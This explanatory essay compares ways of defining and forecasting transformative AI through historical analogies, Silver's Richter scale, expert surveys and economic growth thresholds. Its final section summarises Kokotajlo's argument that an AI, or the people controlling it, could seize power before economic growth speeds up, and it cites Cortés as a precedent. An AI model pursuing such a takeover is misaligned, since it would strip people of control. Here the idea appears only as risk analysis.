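The same figures also support Musk's idea of universal high income, because in an economy this rich a fairly small tax can pay for a large benefit. The owners of capital now receive 950, so a 10% tax on their income would raise 95. If the government gave it all to workers, their total income would rise to 145, almost three times what they had before. But the people who own the machines may have enough political power to prevent the tax. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, quoted by NDTV, warned that AI could increase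 inequality if governments do nothing to manage it.

Fortune (2026) pointed out that Musk has said little about how the payments would work. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he promised "abundance for all" and spoke of ending global poverty, but cheques from the US government would normally go to people in the United States, who make up about 4% of the world's population. He has also changed his account of why people would need the cheques. In October 2025, he wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs. According to Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, he said at the White House in September 2026 that AI would transform jobs without destroying them. Without mass unemployment, his main argument for the cheques is much weaker.

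Amodei is more confident that AI will invent cures than that those cures will reach everyone. Many existing treatments have not yet reached the poorest countries, which he blames partly on corruption and weak institutions. He also worries that some people will refuse the new treatments. If human labour eventually lost its economic value, he thinks cash payments to everyone would probably be only a small part of the solution, and he does not claim to know the rest.

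### Keynes's half-right forecast

The economist John Maynard Keynes made an earlier promise of abundance in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high by 2030, and thought people might work only fifteen hours a week.

The first half, which required growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year, has come true. Real GDP per person is now roughly five times its 1930 level in Britain, and between six and eight times in the United States, depending on the historical estimates used.

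The second half of Keynes's prediction, a 15-hour work week, has not come true. A full-time week was about 48 hours when he wrote, and American private-sector employees now average about 34, including those who work part-time. German workers have some of the shortest hours in the rich world and still average about 26 a week over the whole year.

Averaged over the whole population, including children and pensioners, paid work in the United States comes to about 16 hours a week per person. That is close to the fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted, but the average was already about 16 or 17 when he made the prediction in 1930. Each worker put in longer hours then, but far fewer women had paid jobs.

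People could have taken much more of their new wealth as free time. At today's productivity, an American could earn the average income of 1930 in roughly five hours a week. Few employers offer such a job, and few people would want to live on that income. Some of the extra money buys things that no one could buy in 1930, such as antibiotics. Some of it goes into competition for positional goods, such as a house near the best school. Keynes distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from the desire to be above their neighbours, which he admitted might be impossible to satisfy.

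Musk's prediction that work will become optional within 10 to 20 years, reported in Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*, resembles the failed half of Keynes's forecast, about working hours. It could still come true. Earlier machines made an hour of work more valuable, which gave people a reason to keep working, but AI may make human work nearly worthless. Hours would then fall whether or not people wanted them to, so working hours alone would not show whether a society was at leisure or had mass unemployment.

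### When nothing needs doing

If the largest promises came true, people might have nothing useful left to do. According to Fortune, Musk himself has asked whether people would really want a future in which they got everything they wanted, since their jobs would no longer matter.

Amodei thinks people can find meaning in activities that machines do better. He enjoys swimming and video games even though other people are far better at them, and he expects relationships to matter more than economic work. This is a good answer for someone who loses a job and takes up a hobby.

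The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). In a world with mature technology, people might lose the practical reasons for their hobbies as well as for their jobs. Someone who exercises to stay healthy could take a pill instead, and someone studying a language could have the knowledge put directly into their brain. Parents might wonder whether a machine could bring up their child better.

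Bostrom thought a good life could still contain pleasure, rich experiences and activities that people value for their own sake. People could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but the goal is to get it in with a club, and no machine can achieve that on the golfer's behalf. Other purposes could come from traditions and from promises to other people. Bostrom's answer gives a reason not to dismiss such a world as just a larger supply of consumer goods, though it does not show that such a world is likely.

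### Rewriting a slogan

One could restate "abundance for all" as four statements about 2040, which falls within Musk's 10 to 20 years. The thresholds below are examples, and someone who expects more or less from AI could choose others.

| Statement about 2040 | Recent level |
|---|---|
| An American on median hourly pay can buy a fixed monthly basket of food, energy, transport, medical insurance and rent with half as many hours of work as in 2026. | 120 hours, if the basket costs $3,000 and pay is $25 an hour |
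| Fewer than 1% of people live in extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as less than $3 a day in 2021 prices. | About 10% in 2025 |
| Healthy life expectancy, the number of years a newborn can expect to live in good health, is at least 75 worldwide. | About 62 in 2021, according to the World Health Organization |
| Workers in rich countries average less than 900 hours a year, and median household income after taxes and benefits has not fallen in real terms since 2026. | About 1,740 hours |

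The basket has to include rent, because otherwise falling robot prices could hide rising land prices. If paid work largely disappears, median hourly pay will no longer show what most people can afford, so the first statement would need to compare the basket's price with median income after taxes and benefits. The income condition in the fourth statement prevents mass unemployment from counting as leisure.

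Some of the four statements could easily come true while others fail. Another century like the one after 1930 would probably satisfy the first and fail the fourth. The cures Amodei describes could satisfy the third while high rents kept the first from being met. All four could fail even in a year of record output if AI made the owners of a few American companies enormously rich and changed little for anyone else.

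## Comparing AI with past technologies

Forecasters can make their claims about AI more precise by comparing it with an earlier technology. Someone who says that AI will matter as much as electricity doesn't have to predict which goods or jobs it will affect, but does have to say how much electricity mattered and how to tell whether AI has mattered as much.

### As big as the Industrial Revolution

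The best-known definition of this kind comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written when he led Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose those two because he thought they had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. Two such changes had happened in about 10,000 years, one of them in the past 300, so he thought it would be a mistake to rule out another.

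Karnofsky admitted that this left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed version. AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop some other technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, without help and for about what human workers would cost.
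- It is itself the main cause of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The description about jobs and wages is the easiest to check because it concerns what an AI can do, so no one has to judge whether a transition has happened. But an AI could have that capability while society stayed much as it was. Karnofsky thought that AI this capable would quite likely cause the transition, but he said that neither version of his definition strictly implies the other. The wage test is easier to pass than the jobs test because rich countries pay a large share of the world's wages, so an AI could pass the wage test without being able to do most of the world's jobs.

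An AI could meet any of the descriptions of transformative AI without resembling a human mind. One that was excellent at designing experiments and useless at everything else could qualify, which is the main difference between transformative AI and AGI. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more.

Open Philanthropy later said that most people who read the definition imagined something much smaller. It partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a change on the scale of the second, which brought electricity and cars, or the third, which brought computers. Open Philanthropy meant a far larger change than either.

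According to the note, the full effects also need not be visible within the forecast period, as long as AI has more or less locked them in. Most effects of the Industrial Revolution came after 1810. They may have been inevitable by then, but nobody could have shown it at the time. Likewise, somebody could announce in 2036 that AI had locked in a transformation without pointing to any change. Altman's statement that we are "past the event horizon" has the same weakness.

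### Three levels of transformation

People have used "transformative" to describe AI's effects on anything from business software to changes as large as the beginning of farming. To reduce the confusion, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) proposed two levels of transformative AI in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, and a revised version of the paper has three.

| Level | What changes | Past example | AI that might cause it |
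|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One area of society, such as warfare or education, changes in a way that is practically irreversible. | Nuclear weapons | Drone swarms or mass surveillance |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life change in a way that is practically irreversible. | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Software that makes decisions across many industries |
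| Radically transformative | The change is just as broad, and also large enough to alter measures of human progress radically or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible. | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do most economically useful tasks |

Transformative AI would change more of society than narrowly transformative AI would. Nuclear weapons are an example of narrow change because they changed how great powers fight and threaten each other, while electricity changed almost everything. Radically transformative AI would bring more extreme change than transformative AI, meaning change that is larger relative to the time it takes.

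The middle level draws on the economic concept of general purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy, lead to further inventions and raise productivity widely. The steam engine, the electric motor and the computer are standard examples.

Changes at this level are fairly common. The first version of the paper lists five technological transformations since 1770, identified by the researcher Robert Ayres, from the large-scale use of coal to the spread of computers. They began about fifty years apart on average. If AI becomes transformative at this level by 2040, it will therefore be the next event in a fairly regular series, whereas transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense would be the third such event in 10,000 years.

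Irreversibility, which all three levels require, is a less useful criterion. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s and which we will probably never replace, although many people think other layouts are better. Nobody would call its adoption a transformation, so someone still has to judge whether the area that changed is important. The criterion would also exclude some very large changes. If AI put a third of workers out of a job for fifteen years before they all found new ones, the change would have been reversible, but most of those workers would still call it transformative.

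The levels also refer to AI with the "potential" to cause such changes. That makes sense for planning, since nobody can be sure of a technology's effects in advance. But it means surveillance software on sale today might already count as narrowly transformative, even if no government ever uses it to crush dissent.

Comparing AI with a single past technology is also difficult. Historians do not agree that the steam engine alone caused the Industrial Revolution, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no clear case in which one technology alone caused a radical transformation. They suggest that AI might be different because it is a method for producing many technologies. If so, forecasters have to decide how much of the change caused by those technologies to attribute to AI. For example, if people use AI to design a battery that makes electric aircraft practical, it is unclear whether the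 aircraft are an effect of AI.

### What changed after 1800

Karnofsky's definition depends on how large a change the Industrial Revolution was. Luke Muehlhauser tried to measure that change in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a project that grew out of his research for Open Philanthropy. He looked for aspects of well-being that he could estimate as far back as 1000 BCE and settled on six measures.

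| Measure | Before about 1800 | Afterwards | Weakness of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Between about 25 and 30 years | About 66 years by 2000 | For the early centuries he drew a smooth line to represent historians' views. |
| Income per person, in 1990 dollars | Between about $90 and $200 | $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000 | The early figures are rough estimates. |
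| Extreme poverty | Nearly everyone | A minority of people by 2000 | More precise estimates start in 1820. |
| Energy use per person | Rose very slowly | Shot up soon after 1800 | The figures cover only the leading regions of East and West. |
| War-making capacity | Small gains, such as cavalry | Enormous gains, such as tanks and nuclear weapons | The figures cover the same regions. |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Under 1% in 1800 | Rose steeply | The ratings start in 1800. |

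All six measures of human well-being that Muehlhauser examined changed direction sharply soon after 1800, and he found nothing comparable in the rest of recorded history. The Black Death killed almost 10% of the world's people, but life expectancy soon recovered. The agricultural revolution may have been as important as the Industrial Revolution, but it happened before written records.

By this standard, some wonderful inventions, such as a cure for all cancers, would not be transformative. Curing all cancers would add about three years to American life expectancy, while worldwide life expectancy has risen by about 36 years since the Industrial Revolution. If people lived to 150, as Amodei predicts, that would easily qualify, since it would add about twice that worldwide gain.

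The change was also slow at first. The income figures in the table show average growth of about 0.8% a year from 1800 to 1850, 1.6% from 1850 to 1900 and 2.3% in the twentieth century. A British economist in 1830, when historians usually say the Industrial Revolution ended, would have found little in world statistics to suggest that anything extraordinary was happening. If AI followed the same path, its effects could look small for decades. To meet a deadline of ten or fifteen years, AI's effects would therefore have to be as large as the Industrial Revolution's and come much faster.

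Muehlhauser did not say how many of the six measures would have to change again for AI to count. Requiring all six would be too strict, because some have little room left to change. About 10% of people now live in extreme poverty, for example, so the rate cannot fall by nearly as much as it has since 1800. Requiring only one would be too lax, because war-making capacity might change without the others. He included it because a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can usually fly people and goods there too, but a country might use AI to build superb autonomous weapons while its citizens' incomes and health stayed the same.

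The list also leaves out happiness and relationships, because Muehlhauser found no long-run data on them, so an AI that made everyone richer but lonelier would score well. For convenience, he assumed that the Industrial Revolution had caused all the improvements on the list, but he thought this was quite plausibly wrong. If sewers, vaccines and political reform were responsible for much of the gain, then a technology "as big as the Industrial Revolution" would have to match several large changes at once.

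His standard covers disasters as well as improvements. No catastrophe in recorded history has been bad enough to undo the gains since 1800, so he had to guess how bad one would need to be. He would start to worry seriously about an event that killed at least 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people today.

### The household test

The economist Robert Gordon uses everyday life to argue that recent technology has changed less than people think. In *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016), he distinguishes three industrial revolutions. The first, from 1770 to 1830, brought steam engines and railways. The second produced electricity, the internal combustion engine, the telephone, plastics and antibiotics, mostly between 1870 and 1940. The third has brought computers, the internet and mobile phones since 1960.

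Gordon considers the second industrial revolution by far the most important. *The end of economic growth* (Gordon, 2016) describes working-class Americans of 1870 who carried water in from outside, heated it over a fire and bathed in a tub in the kitchen, some only once a month. No American home had electricity in 1880. By 1940 nearly all urban homes had it, 94% had water and sewer pipes, and more than half had a refrigerator. Since 1970, by contrast, the microwave oven has been the only new kitchen appliance to make much difference.

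Gordon says progress since 1970 has been fast in entertainment, communication and information, but Americans spent only about 7% of GDP on all three in 2014. Food, clothing, housing, transport and health have improved more slowly than they had before. Total factor productivity grew almost three times as fast from 1920 to 1970 as it did before or afterwards. GDP probably understates the difference, because it leaves out much of the value of running water and of the fall in infant deaths, from 22% of babies in 1890 to less than 1% in the later twentieth century.

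The Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers* describes a choice that Gordon has given audiences. They can keep running water and everything else invented before 2002 but nothing since, or keep recent inventions such as the iPhone and Facebook but give up running water and indoor toilets. Audiences laugh because the choice is so easy. Kevin Kelly, who writes the technology blog The Technium, thought Gordon was wrong to conclude that growth was over for a while.

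The choice is also an unfair test of the newer inventions, because it compares about a decade of new products with one of the best inventions in history. People would probably choose running water over the inventions of 1950 to 1960 too. A fairer test compares periods of equal length. A reader did this in a comment on the philosopher Max More's post about the Singularity. Between 1925 and 1975, the reader wrote, people acquired radio, television, air conditioning, flush toilets and a full set of household appliances. Over the next fifty years, they got personal computers, the internet and smartphones. The reader asked which period had changed daily life more.

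The reader added that American productivity rose by 110% from 1950 to 1985, but by only 79% from 1985 to 2020. Annual growth fell from about 2.1% to 1.7%, when we would expect it to rise if technology were accelerating smoothly. The reader overstated the case by claiming that growth was always faster in the earlier of any two equal periods since 1950. Gordon's figures show that productivity grew by 2.26% a year from 1994 to 2004, faster than in the decade before. A reply to the comment accepted that growth had not accelerated but said many people who expect the Singularity are predicting a break in the trend. Slow growth in the past is evidence against Kurzweil's smooth curves, but not against that prediction.

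Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?* quotes the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who made a similar argument using the life of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. During her life she saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%.

These comparisons give a test for whether AI has caused only a minor change. Suppose in 2045 a family uses AI to choose films, draft letters and help with homework, but still cooks, cleans, commutes and falls ill as it did in 2025. Gordon would probably call that a continuation of what computers have done since 1970. If robots instead did all the housework and looked after an elderly parent, and new drugs kept that parent healthy for another twenty years, the household would have changed about as much as households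 did between 1870 and 1940.

The test is biased against newer inventions, because a home can get running water only once. Gordon himself says that many achievements from 1870 to 1970 were unrepeatable. A very powerful technology might fail the test because earlier ones had already solved the worst problems in rich families' homes. The test would also miss most changes in science, war and politics.

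How fast technology seems to change also depends on which part of the economy a person sees. Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012) observed that people whose lives centre on computers have experienced extremely rapid change, while progress outside computing has slowed to a crawl. This is a reason to ask people outside the AI industry how much AI has changed their lives.

### From Post-it notes to a new epoch

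Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts, proposed a finer ranking, the ten-level Technological Richter Scale, in his book *On the Edge* (2024). The first five levels run from a half-formed thought in the shower to a successful product such as Cool Ranch Doritos. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* describes the upper levels and quotes Silver at length.

| Level | Silver's description | His examples |
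|---|---|---|
| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year, with some effects beyond its own field | Post-it notes at the bottom, the video recorder near the top |
| 7 | One of the leading inventions of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards near the bottom, social media near the top |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, which disrupts the whole of society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
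| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet as well as for humanity | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

Silver borrowed two features from the earthquake scale. He says that it is logarithmic, so a magnitude 7 earthquake is ten times as powerful as a magnitude 6, and that magnitude 6 earthquakes are about ten times as common. (One step actually means ten times as much ground movement and about 32 times as much energy.) If technologies work the same way, the internet is ten times as important as a typical level 7 invention, and agriculture is ten times as important as the internet.

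The names of the levels suggest that each is about ten times as rare as the one below, since a century is ten decades. The examples fit this only loosely. Electricity, cars and the internet are all classed as technologies of the century, yet all three reached the public within little more than a hundred years.

Yudkowsky's older Future Shock Levels look similar but instead grade people by which future technologies they can face with "calm acceptance". According to the Foresight Institute, people have probably found their own level when the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones seem flaky. Someone at a high level might find Musk's penthouses dull and someone at a low level might find them absurd, but neither reaction is evidence about what AI will do.

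### What experts expect by 2040

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a repeated survey based on Silver's scale. Through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute asks the same people for forecasts about AI every month. When the institute reported on the first three waves, the panel had 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

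The panel's members estimated the probability that AI's effect on society by 2040 would reach each level of the scale. In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, experts gave on average a 63% chance of at least level 8, including a 32% chance of at least level 9. They gave a 15% chance of level 6 or below. The public gave a 43% chance of at least level 8.

In the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, or 70% in total. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, with 34%, 23% and 8.5%, although they had predicted less effect from AI than the experts did in the first wave.

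Differences between the waves could partly reflect who took part, so the best evidence of changing views comes from people who answered both times.

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The share of these experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8. But individual forecasts moved in both directions. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by as much. One level on this logarithmic scale is a tenfold change, so about a quarter of participants changed their forecast by more than a factor of ten. Many of them probably don't have settled views about where AI belongs on the scale.

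The average also gives a poor idea of how much change the experts expect. If each level really is ten times as important as the one below, and a level 8 technology has an importance of 1, the experts' probabilities imply an expected importance of about 14. Four fifths of that comes from their 11% chance of level 10. If each level is only twice as important as the one below, the expected importance is about 1.4, even though the average level is still about 8.

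Before the survey, Mowshowitz wrote in a post on Silver's scale that he found it hard to imagine AI reaching level 9 and stopping there, because an AI that powerful would probably help people build machines smarter than themselves, which would bring AI to level 10. The experts thought AI was more than twice as likely to be at level 9 as at level 10 in 2040. Their forecasts are compatible with his argument, because AI might, for example, reach level 9 in 2038 and level 10 in 2045.

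The institute places both the Industrial Revolution and the printing press at level 9, but the effect of the printing press is hard to detect in Muehlhauser's measures of income and life expectancy. An expert who expects AI to be as important as printing could give level 9 a high probability without expecting anything like the Industrial Revolution, so the experts' 35% chance of level 9 or 10 is not the same as the chance of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

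### What a level leaves open

The main weakness of the scale is that it has no unit of measurement. Nobody can measure the importance of the wheel the way seismologists measure the energy of an earthquake. The claim that the scale is logarithmic therefore has no exact meaning, because we don't know what increases tenfold. Economic growth would supply a unit, but it has problems of its own.

Because the scale has no unit, people disagree about where technologies belong on it. Silver put the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, at level 7 and the microwave oven at level 6. Zvi Mowshowitz asked his Twitter followers to compare the blockchain with several level 6 inventions, and it lost so badly that he moved it to the bottom of level 6. Microwaves lost just as clearly to level 7 inventions. Electricity easily beat the internet and cars, although Silver put all three at level 8.

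His followers are not a representative sample, but the method is good. People find it easier to say which of two inventions matters more than to score either one. With enough votes, one could rank inventions the way chess ratings rank players. The ranking would measure opinions about importance, which is still more than the scale offers now.

A technology's rank also depends on when people judge it. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but Gordon notes that electric factories did not bring a surge in productivity until the early 1920s. Somebody who ranked electricity in 1900 might well have put it at level 7. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so in 2040 it will be about as old as Edison's station was in 1900. Two experts who expect the same events by 2040 could likewise choose different levels, because one is thinking of how AI will look that year and the other of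 how historians will eventually judge it.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest problem case. Silver puts them at level 9, above electricity, because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, although he admits that their effect on daily life isn't obvious to people whom a nuclear power protects. He is ranking them by what they might do, though he seems to rank cars and credit cards by their effects so far. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who look at how many areas of life have changed, put nuclear weapons a level below electricity. In the first version of their paper, however, they treated nuclear power as a general purpose technology alongside electricity.

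If AI in 2040 could kill everyone but had harmed nobody, and most people lived much as they do now, Silver's treatment of nuclear weapons would justify level 9. Part of the experts' 24% in the survey could therefore come from people who expect great danger but little change in daily life.

The level someone chooses also doesn't show whether they expect the effects to be good or bad. Someone who expects AI to end disease and someone who expects it to end humanity could both choose level 10. On a separate question in the 2026 wave, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years. But 68% of experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. None of Muehlhauser's measures would detect such a decline, but someone using Silver's scale could take it into account.

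That breadth is useful because it lets people combine effects on war, health, politics and private life that no single statistic covers. The scale is also precise enough to separate very different expectations, such as that AI will be like credit cards or that it will be like agriculture, even if the boundary between levels 8 and 9 is vague. Mowshowitz suggests using the scale to find out what people actually disagree about. Many people who say that AI will turn out fine mean that it will stop at about level 8, and some might agree that a level 10 technology would be dangerous. They could then argue about how powerful AI will become instead of whether to worry.

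The scale is also useful for tracking opinion, because a person who uses it oddly will probably use it the same way nine months later. The rise among repeat respondents is therefore better evidence than the levels. To make the levels easier to interpret, the panel could first ask each member to place ten past technologies on the scale, including electricity, the printing press and nuclear weapons. Someone who puts nuclear weapons at level 7 means something different by a forecast of level 9 than someone who agrees with Silver.

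## Growth rates as a threshold for transformation

Unlike Silver's scale, economic growth has a unit of measurement, so several researchers have used growth rates to define transformative AI or to describe how suddenly it might arrive. Their thresholds range from roughly 5% to 100% a year, so the same forecast can meet one definition and fall far short of another.

### Four growth tests

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) to estimate when developers could afford enough computing power to train a transformative AI model. She made Karnofsky's comparison to the Industrial Revolution more precise by defining transformative AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming people use it wherever that would be profitable. Her colleague Davidson restates this as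 growth of roughly 20% to 30% a year.

The definition has no deadline, but Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. She based these estimates on comparisons of AI training with the computation done by human brains and by evolution. The summary's author suspects that Cotra would have used the same comparisons with a somewhat different definition, so her dates are not evidence that growth will reach 20% or 30%.

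Her assumption about profitable use also makes the definition harder to check. If governments kept AI out of hospitals and building sites, growth might stay at 3% even though the software could have raised it to 30%. It is unclear whether an illegal use that would make money counts as profitable.

Davidson's threshold is easier to check because it refers to growth that actually happens. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) asks whether the world economy, which has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, could grow by 30% a year this century. He wanted to know whether economics gave a strong reason to reject Cotra's forecast, and he concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

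Most economists would have been more sceptical. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. He gave the survey limited weight because the experts rated their own expertise on the subject at only about 6 out of 10 and the survey had not mentioned advanced AI.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used growth to answer a different question, whether powerful AI will arrive gradually. He predicted "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

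Suppose output grows by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in four successive years and then doubles in the fifth. Output has grown 2.4-fold by the end of the fourth year, so Christiano would call this change gradual. If output instead grows by 3% a year for three years, 20% in the fourth and 100% in the fifth, the change is sudden. The test assumes that output will eventually double in a single year, so it can distinguish two kinds of transformation but cannot show whether one will happen.

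Even steady progress in AI could fail Christiano's test. A participant in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on LessWrong, considered a world in which AI can replace people completely. If people produce 100 a year and AI output triples every year until it also reaches 100, total output rises from about 101 to 200 in the last four years, and any small growth in human output completes the doubling. The next year AI produces 300 and the total doubles again, to 400, so this growth only just passes as gradual.

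If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the total first doubles within a single year as AI output rises from 12.5 to 125. Over the previous four years, the total rises by only an eighth. The change therefore counts as sudden, even though AI output grows at a constant percentage rate. In this simple model, the change is sudden if AI output grows more than about threefold a year.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal set a much lower threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025). They require total factor productivity to grow at a sustained rate of at least three to five times its historical average. If that average is 1% a year, the threshold is 3% to 5%. Output per worker would eventually grow by about 4.5% to 7.5% a year, because a more productive economy can also afford more equipment.

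Applying the threshold requires choosing a historical average. Gordon's period of fast American productivity growth, from 1920 to 1970, comes close to the lowest version of the threshold when measured against the slower periods before and after it.

One advantage of basing the threshold on productivity is that a boom in data-centre construction alone would not meet it. But the threshold could also miss an enormous change. If AI systems could do every job, and firms doubled the number of AI systems and machines every year, output could double every year too. Statisticians would count the AI systems as capital, so they might attribute all the growth to extra capital and none to productivity.

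### The ladder

The table lists these thresholds alongside historical growth rates. The earliest dates are when world growth first passed the given rate, according to Davidson. The post-war figure comes from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and the figure for China is based on official statistics.

| Growth per year | Historical marker or threshold | Output added in ten years by an economy that starts at 100 |
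|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | World, around 5000 BCE, when farming was spreading | 0.3 |
| 0.3% | World, around 1400, when most people farmed | 3 |
| 2% | Britain in the early nineteenth century | 22 |
| 3% | World average since 1900 | 34 |
| 4.9% | World during the post-war boom, 1950 to 1973 | 61 |
| 4.5% to 7.5% | Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's threshold, converted to output per worker | 55 to 106 |
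| 10% | China, 1978 to 2010, one of the fastest long national catch-ups | 159 |
| 19% | Christiano's four-year doubling | 466 |
| 20% to 30% | Cotra's threshold, as Davidson restates it | 519 to 1,279 |
| More than 30% | Davidson's threshold | More than 1,279 |
| 100% | Christiano's one-year doubling | 102,300 |

Some forecasts that sound dramatic are low by these standards. Karger and colleagues' experts expected 4% growth in the United States under rapid AI progress, about what the country averaged during the post-war boom. The 15% growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would be astonishing for a rich country but still below Cotra's threshold.

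China could grow at 10% a year partly because it could adopt technologies that richer countries had already developed. The world as a whole has no richer economy to copy, so 10% growth worldwide would be much stranger than 10% growth in one country.

Small countries can also grow very fast for reasons that have little to do with technology. Guyana started pumping offshore oil in 2019, and its economy grew by more than 60% in 2022. That would count as transformative if Davidson's 30% threshold applied to single countries. But Cotra, Davidson and Christiano set their thresholds for the world economy, whose growth no single oilfield could raise by nearly as much.

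### The Industrial Revolution would fail the 30% test

Cotra derived her threshold from a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, but the Industrial Revolution never produced growth of 20% or 30% a year. British output grew by less than 1% a year in the middle of the eighteenth century and by about 2% a year in the first three decades of the nineteenth. It has not grown by 30% in any year since 1760.

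The Industrial Revolution mattered because growth continued for so long. At 2% a year, an economy takes about 133 years to grow as much as it would in ten years at 30%. Meeting the 30% test would therefore require something like the Industrial Revolution at thirteen times the speed. Someone who says AI will be as big as the Industrial Revolution is not necessarily forecasting 30% annual growth.

The tenfold comparison works better for changes in the growth rate. According to the figures Davidson uses, world growth rose from 0.3% to 3% between about 1400 and the early twentieth century. The previous tenfold rise, from 0.03% to 0.3%, took about 6,400 years. Going from 3% to 30% would be a third tenfold rise. But the last one took five centuries, so a threshold based on tenfold acceleration also needs a deadline. If growth rose slowly to 30% by the year 2500, few people would call it the transformation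 that today's forecasters predicted.

The Industrial Revolution was also gradual by Christiano's standard. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked whether world output had ever doubled in some period without first doubling in a period up to four times as long. The only apparent exceptions were between 4000 and 3000 BCE and, less clearly, between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, around the beginning of agriculture. The evidence for both is thin, because the estimates for that era are thousands of years apart. If AI made output double in one year without a four-year doubling first, the change would be more abrupt than any in the better-documented part of economic history.

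A 30% threshold would miss some changes that are almost as large. At 25% a year, world output would grow more than ninefold in a decade without meeting the threshold. If AI raised output tenfold over forty years, growth would average 5.9% a year, which passes only one test in the table, that of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal.

A recovery could also pass the test. If a war or pandemic cut world output by a quarter, 33% growth the next year would only restore output to its earlier level. A careful version of the test would require output to rise 30% above its previous peak, or fast growth to last several years.

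### Why researchers use output

Output is an attractive measure of transformation because governments already track it. Two people who disagree about AI can agree in advance to accept a World Bank figure, but no organisation publishes an official rating of AI's importance on Silver's scale.

The growth rate also combines many changes in one number. AI might design drugs, drive lorries or run factories, and a forecaster can predict fast growth without knowing which will come first. Output is weighted by price, so $1 billion of new medicine counts as much as $1 billion of new houses.

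Researchers also have estimates of world output going back thousands of years, so they can compare a forecast with earlier transformations. No other economic measure this broad has such a long record, although the early figures are rough.

Christiano's further reason was that he considered growth a good barometer of other effects of AI, including large military advantages. If AI can double world output in a year, the country that controls it can probably also build far better weapons than its rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who works on the risks of AI, disputes this assumption.

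### Power may change hands before output grows

Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that people who worry about AI should care most about the point of no return, the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could happen years before or after growth in gross world product speeds up.

He mainly argues that one set of AI abilities would speed up the world economy after some delay, and another set would let an AI, or the people who control it, take power after a different delay. Nobody has shown that the two sets will arrive together or that the delays will be similar, so growth statistics could look normal when the point of no return arrives.

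Cost is one reason the economic effect might come later. To automate millions of jobs, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. A single system that costs $1 million a day could do almost none of those jobs profitably, but a political faction might still pay that much for its advice on how to win power. Adoption could delay the economic effect further, because companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. Taking power can be faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only about two years.

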